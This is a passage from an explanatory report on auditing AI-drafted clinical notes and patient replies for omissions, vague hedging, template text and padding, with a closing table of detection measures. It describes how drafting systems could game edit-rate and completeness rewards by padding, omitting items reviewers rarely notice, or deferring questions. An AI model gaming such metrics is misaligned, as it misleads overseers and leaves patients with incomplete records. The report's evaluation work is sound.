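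Models are no better at judging whether answers to patients' questions are complete. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared three models' judgments with those based on clinicians' annotations. Even with the models' help, clinicians would have had to read at least 90% of all the answers to catch 90% of the incomplete ones. When a model and the clinicians agreed that an answer was incomplete, their reasons fully matched only 24.6% of the time. In one case, the clinician's reason was that the answer didn't warn about lifting weights that could fall on the patient's abdomen, while the model's stated reason was that it didn't list conditions that make exercise unsafe.

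A checklist that a model writes can also omit items. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, found that models are much better at judging whether an answer is acceptable than at listing every acceptable answer. When models reviewed such lists, they found wrongly included answers six to seven times as often as missing ones. Letting a model reason at length closed the gap between judging and listing when a short rule defined the right answers, such as "words with a double letter", but no short rule defines what belongs in a visit note.

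Listing facts from a transcript is easier, because the transcript is in the model's input. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, automated extraction recovered 646 of 650 facts that people had written down for mock consultations. Some things should be in a document whether or not anyone mentioned them, such as allergies before a prescription, and clinicians should still check any list of these.

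Software can also show reviewers possible gaps before they sign. The system in *CARE* scores each sentence of the source record for importance and for how well the summary covers it, then highlights sentences that seem important and missing from the summary. *CARE* sets the cut-offs using labeled examples so that, on average, the system would fail to highlight no more than 15% of true omissions.

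In the small experiment described earlier, clinicians working alone found 50.4% of the omissions. With the software, they found 60.3% themselves, and 79.0% were either found by them or highlighted by the software. Reviews took about 11 minutes either way. However, by an automated measure, editing reduced omissions by similar amounts with and without the software. Larger records also give reviewers more to reread. The software highlighted 29% of sentences in visit transcripts but 62% in one set of hospital records, and it helps little if reviewers have to reread most of the record.

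### What reviewers add and what they miss

Edit records are more useful if software counts insertions separately from other changes, which takes almost no extra work. In the opening example, this count would show that reviewers added 400 words to system B's drafts and only 100 to system A's, even though the edit rates were equal. Some additions are information the system never had, so someone should check a sample of them against the source record, as Akhlaghi and colleagues did in Melbourne.

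An insertion count still covers only the gaps that reviewers noticed. To estimate the rest, a hospital can plant omissions. It takes complete drafts, deletes one known fact from each, and measures how often reviewers restore it. If they restore one planted fact in five, then

missing items ≈ restored items / 0.2,

which gives 10 / 0.2 = 50 for system A and 40 / 0.2 = 200 for system B. If the true rate is one in ten, both estimates should be twice as high, but B still omits four times as much as A.

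Reviewers should check documents with planted gaps in a test environment, or someone must put the deleted fact back before the document takes effect. Facts are also hard to delete completely. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* reports that 44% of attempts to do so in a note failed, mostly because the fact still appeared in another form or the note no longer read naturally. Planted gaps may therefore be easier or harder to notice than real ones. A law firm could run the same test by deleting the breach-notice clause from a contract.

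Another method is to have some professionals write before they see the draft. On a random sample of visits, the doctor lists the main findings and the plan, then opens the draft and compares the two. Even if her list is incomplete, the share of her items that appear in the draft is a fair estimate of the draft's completeness, as long as she forgets things at random. It should be about 95% for system A and 80% for system B. If she and the system both tend to skip the same minor facts, the estimate will be too high.

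For a patient message, the clinician can write the whole reply before reading the draft. This takes as long as working without a draft, but it shows when the draft only tells the patient to book an appointment and the clinician would have answered the question. Because writing first also makes gaps easier to notice, as it probably did for the doctors in the study by Moramarco and colleagues, these cases should stay out of the ordinary edit statistics.

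### Vague and repeated wording

Auditors can measure vagueness by picking out details that have a definite value in the source record, such as a date, dose, side of the body or deadline, and checking whether the document gives the same value, a vaguer one or none. The patient who stopped lisinopril in March because of a cough gave the drug's name, the month, her reason for stopping and whether her blood pressure rose or fell. A note that she "has had some difficulty with blood pressure medication" keeps none of these details.

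This test doesn't penalize justified hedging. If the patient couldn't remember the month, there was no definite value to lose. Auditors should also record wording that is firmer than the source. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* describes a clinician who said "i think you've got a little contusion" and a reference note that recorded the contusion as a definite diagnosis.

The test may be hard to automate. The separate-steps method in that study graded each fact as fully, partly or not recorded, but a diagnostic based on those grades did not hold up on new notes. A team that wants to track vague wording should have people check a sample of the partial grades.

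Software can measure template text by counting how many of a draft's sentences appear nearly word for word in other patients' drafts. Devatine and Abraham's compression distance, which counts the new phrases needed to turn a draft into its final version, could be adapted for the same purpose. It would then count the new phrases needed to write a draft from other patients' drafts. A draft that needed few new phrases would be mostly standard wording.

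A repeated sentence can still be useful if it would be false for some other patient. "No known drug allergies" appears in many notes, but it would be false for a patient with an allergy, and recording it can prevent a death. "Discussed next steps with patient" is less informative because it fits almost everyone. Reviewers could therefore read a repeated sentence beside another patient's record and mark whether it would still be true. In contracts, where standard clauses have legal value, the better test is whether the draft reflects what the parties agreed for this deal.

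### What happens after signing

None of these measures covers what happens after the document is signed. Sorin and Klang argue that studies should follow the information into later notes, referrals, orders, patient instructions and AI summaries. Studies would then check whether the information was complete and correct when someone reused it, whether anyone corrected it, and whether it affected care. Their article is a short commentary with no data, but comparing drafts with final documents cannot answer these questions.

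A hospital could count corrections to signed notes, patients who write again with the same question, and insurers' requests for missing information. A law firm could count amendments and disputes over terms that a draft omitted or left vague. Most of these records already exist, though linking them to particular drafts takes work.

Recorded corrections are a weak signal, however. Suppose 2% of retained omissions lead to one. System A's 40 retained omissions would produce about one correction and system B's 160 about three, too few to tell the systems apart. Sicker patients also have more follow-up, so a fair comparison would assign the systems to clinicians or visits at random. With contracts, a dispute may arise years after the firm has replaced the system. Correction counts are most useful for finding cases to investigate, and a low count doesn't show that the documents were complete.

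### Rewarding completeness without longer documents

If a company selects or trains systems for completeness, the systems may include everything, and clinicians already complain that some drafts are too long.

One experiment tried to reward completeness and accuracy together. Jhaveri, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Long-Form Clinical Text Generation with Claim-Based Rewards*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to write visit notes. For each conversation, GPT-4o listed the claims it contained. The model wrote three notes, and software scored each with DocLens, using the conversation's claims as the reference. With P for precision and R for recall, the reward was

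10 × 2PR / (P + R).

Training then made above-average notes more likely and below-average ones less likely. Recall rose from 0.646 to 0.692, and precision from 0.844 to 0.899. On a second collection of visits not used in training, recall rose from 0.652 to 0.697 and precision from 0.886 to 0.908. GPT-5 compared notes from the second collection and more often preferred the trained model's notes for completeness and for brevity. It rated the two models about equally on factual accuracy.

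Completeness therefore improved without an obvious loss of accuracy or increase in length. The evidence is limited because the same tool supplied both the reward and the main scores, and no clinician judged the notes. The precision term should discourage the invented vital signs that Dandapanthula and colleagues saw with their flawed completeness score, because nothing in the conversation supports them.

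But the precision term might not discourage padding. Suppose a conversation contains 60 facts, 20 of which belong in the note. A good short note has 18 of those 20 and two others, while a note that copies the whole conversation has all 60.

| | Short note | Copied conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Precision and recall, judged against all 60 facts | 1.00 and 0.33 | 1.00 and 1.00 |
| Reward | 5 | 10 |
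| Precision and recall, judged against the 20 that belong | 0.90 and 0.90 | 0.33 and 1.00 |
| Reward | 9 | 5 |

Changing the reference reverses the ranking. Jhaveri and colleagues may have avoided the problem because GPT-4o's list was concise or because the small model never produced copied text. A company that trained harder against a longer list might encounter it.

The remedy is to score completeness only on items that belong in the document, and to report relevance and length beside it. Relevance is the share of the draft's claims that belong in the document, so padding lowers it even when the padding is true. A company could then accept a new system only if completeness rises, relevance holds steady and length stays within a limit chosen by the documents' readers. The three figures should be kept separate, not averaged as DeepScribe's are.

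The hard part of detecting omissions is deciding which facts a document needs. When the separate-steps method in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* treated supporting facts as essential, it caught 59% of notes with omissions but also flagged 36% of complete ones. When the models that DeLucia and colleagues tested wrongly called an answer incomplete, at least half the time it was because they flagged inessential gaps. A drafting system trained on such a judge's scores would learn to pad its documents with inessential facts.

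Coverage can also make errors harder to notice. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) warns that incorrect output can look like an expert's because it covers so much. A completeness score therefore needs a separate check for false statements.

The table matches each way of lowering edit counts or edit rates with the measure most likely to expose it.

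| Strategy | Measure | Sign to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Omitting an item entirely | Sampled audit or claim recall, based on the source record | The item is in the source record but in neither the draft nor the final document |
| Omitting an item from the section where readers look for it | Completeness scored section by section | An allergy appears in the history but not in the allergy list |
| Omitting items that reviewers rarely notice | Insertions counted separately, combined with planted omissions | Reviewers restore few planted facts, so the true number of gaps is several times the number they fill |
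| Leaving out the reasons for a plan | Tracking after signing | Later clinicians ask why, or continue a plan that no longer makes sense |
| Evasive hedging | Specificity check against the source record | The source gives a date, dose or deadline and the document gives a vaguer one |
| Template text in place of facts | Repeated wording across cases, with claim recall | The same sentences appear in many documents and would be true of almost any case |
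| Padding that lowers the edit rate | Relevance and length | Documents grow longer while completeness stays the same |
| Replies that only defer | Clinicians write a reply before seeing the draft | The clinician answers the question and the draft only suggests an appointment |
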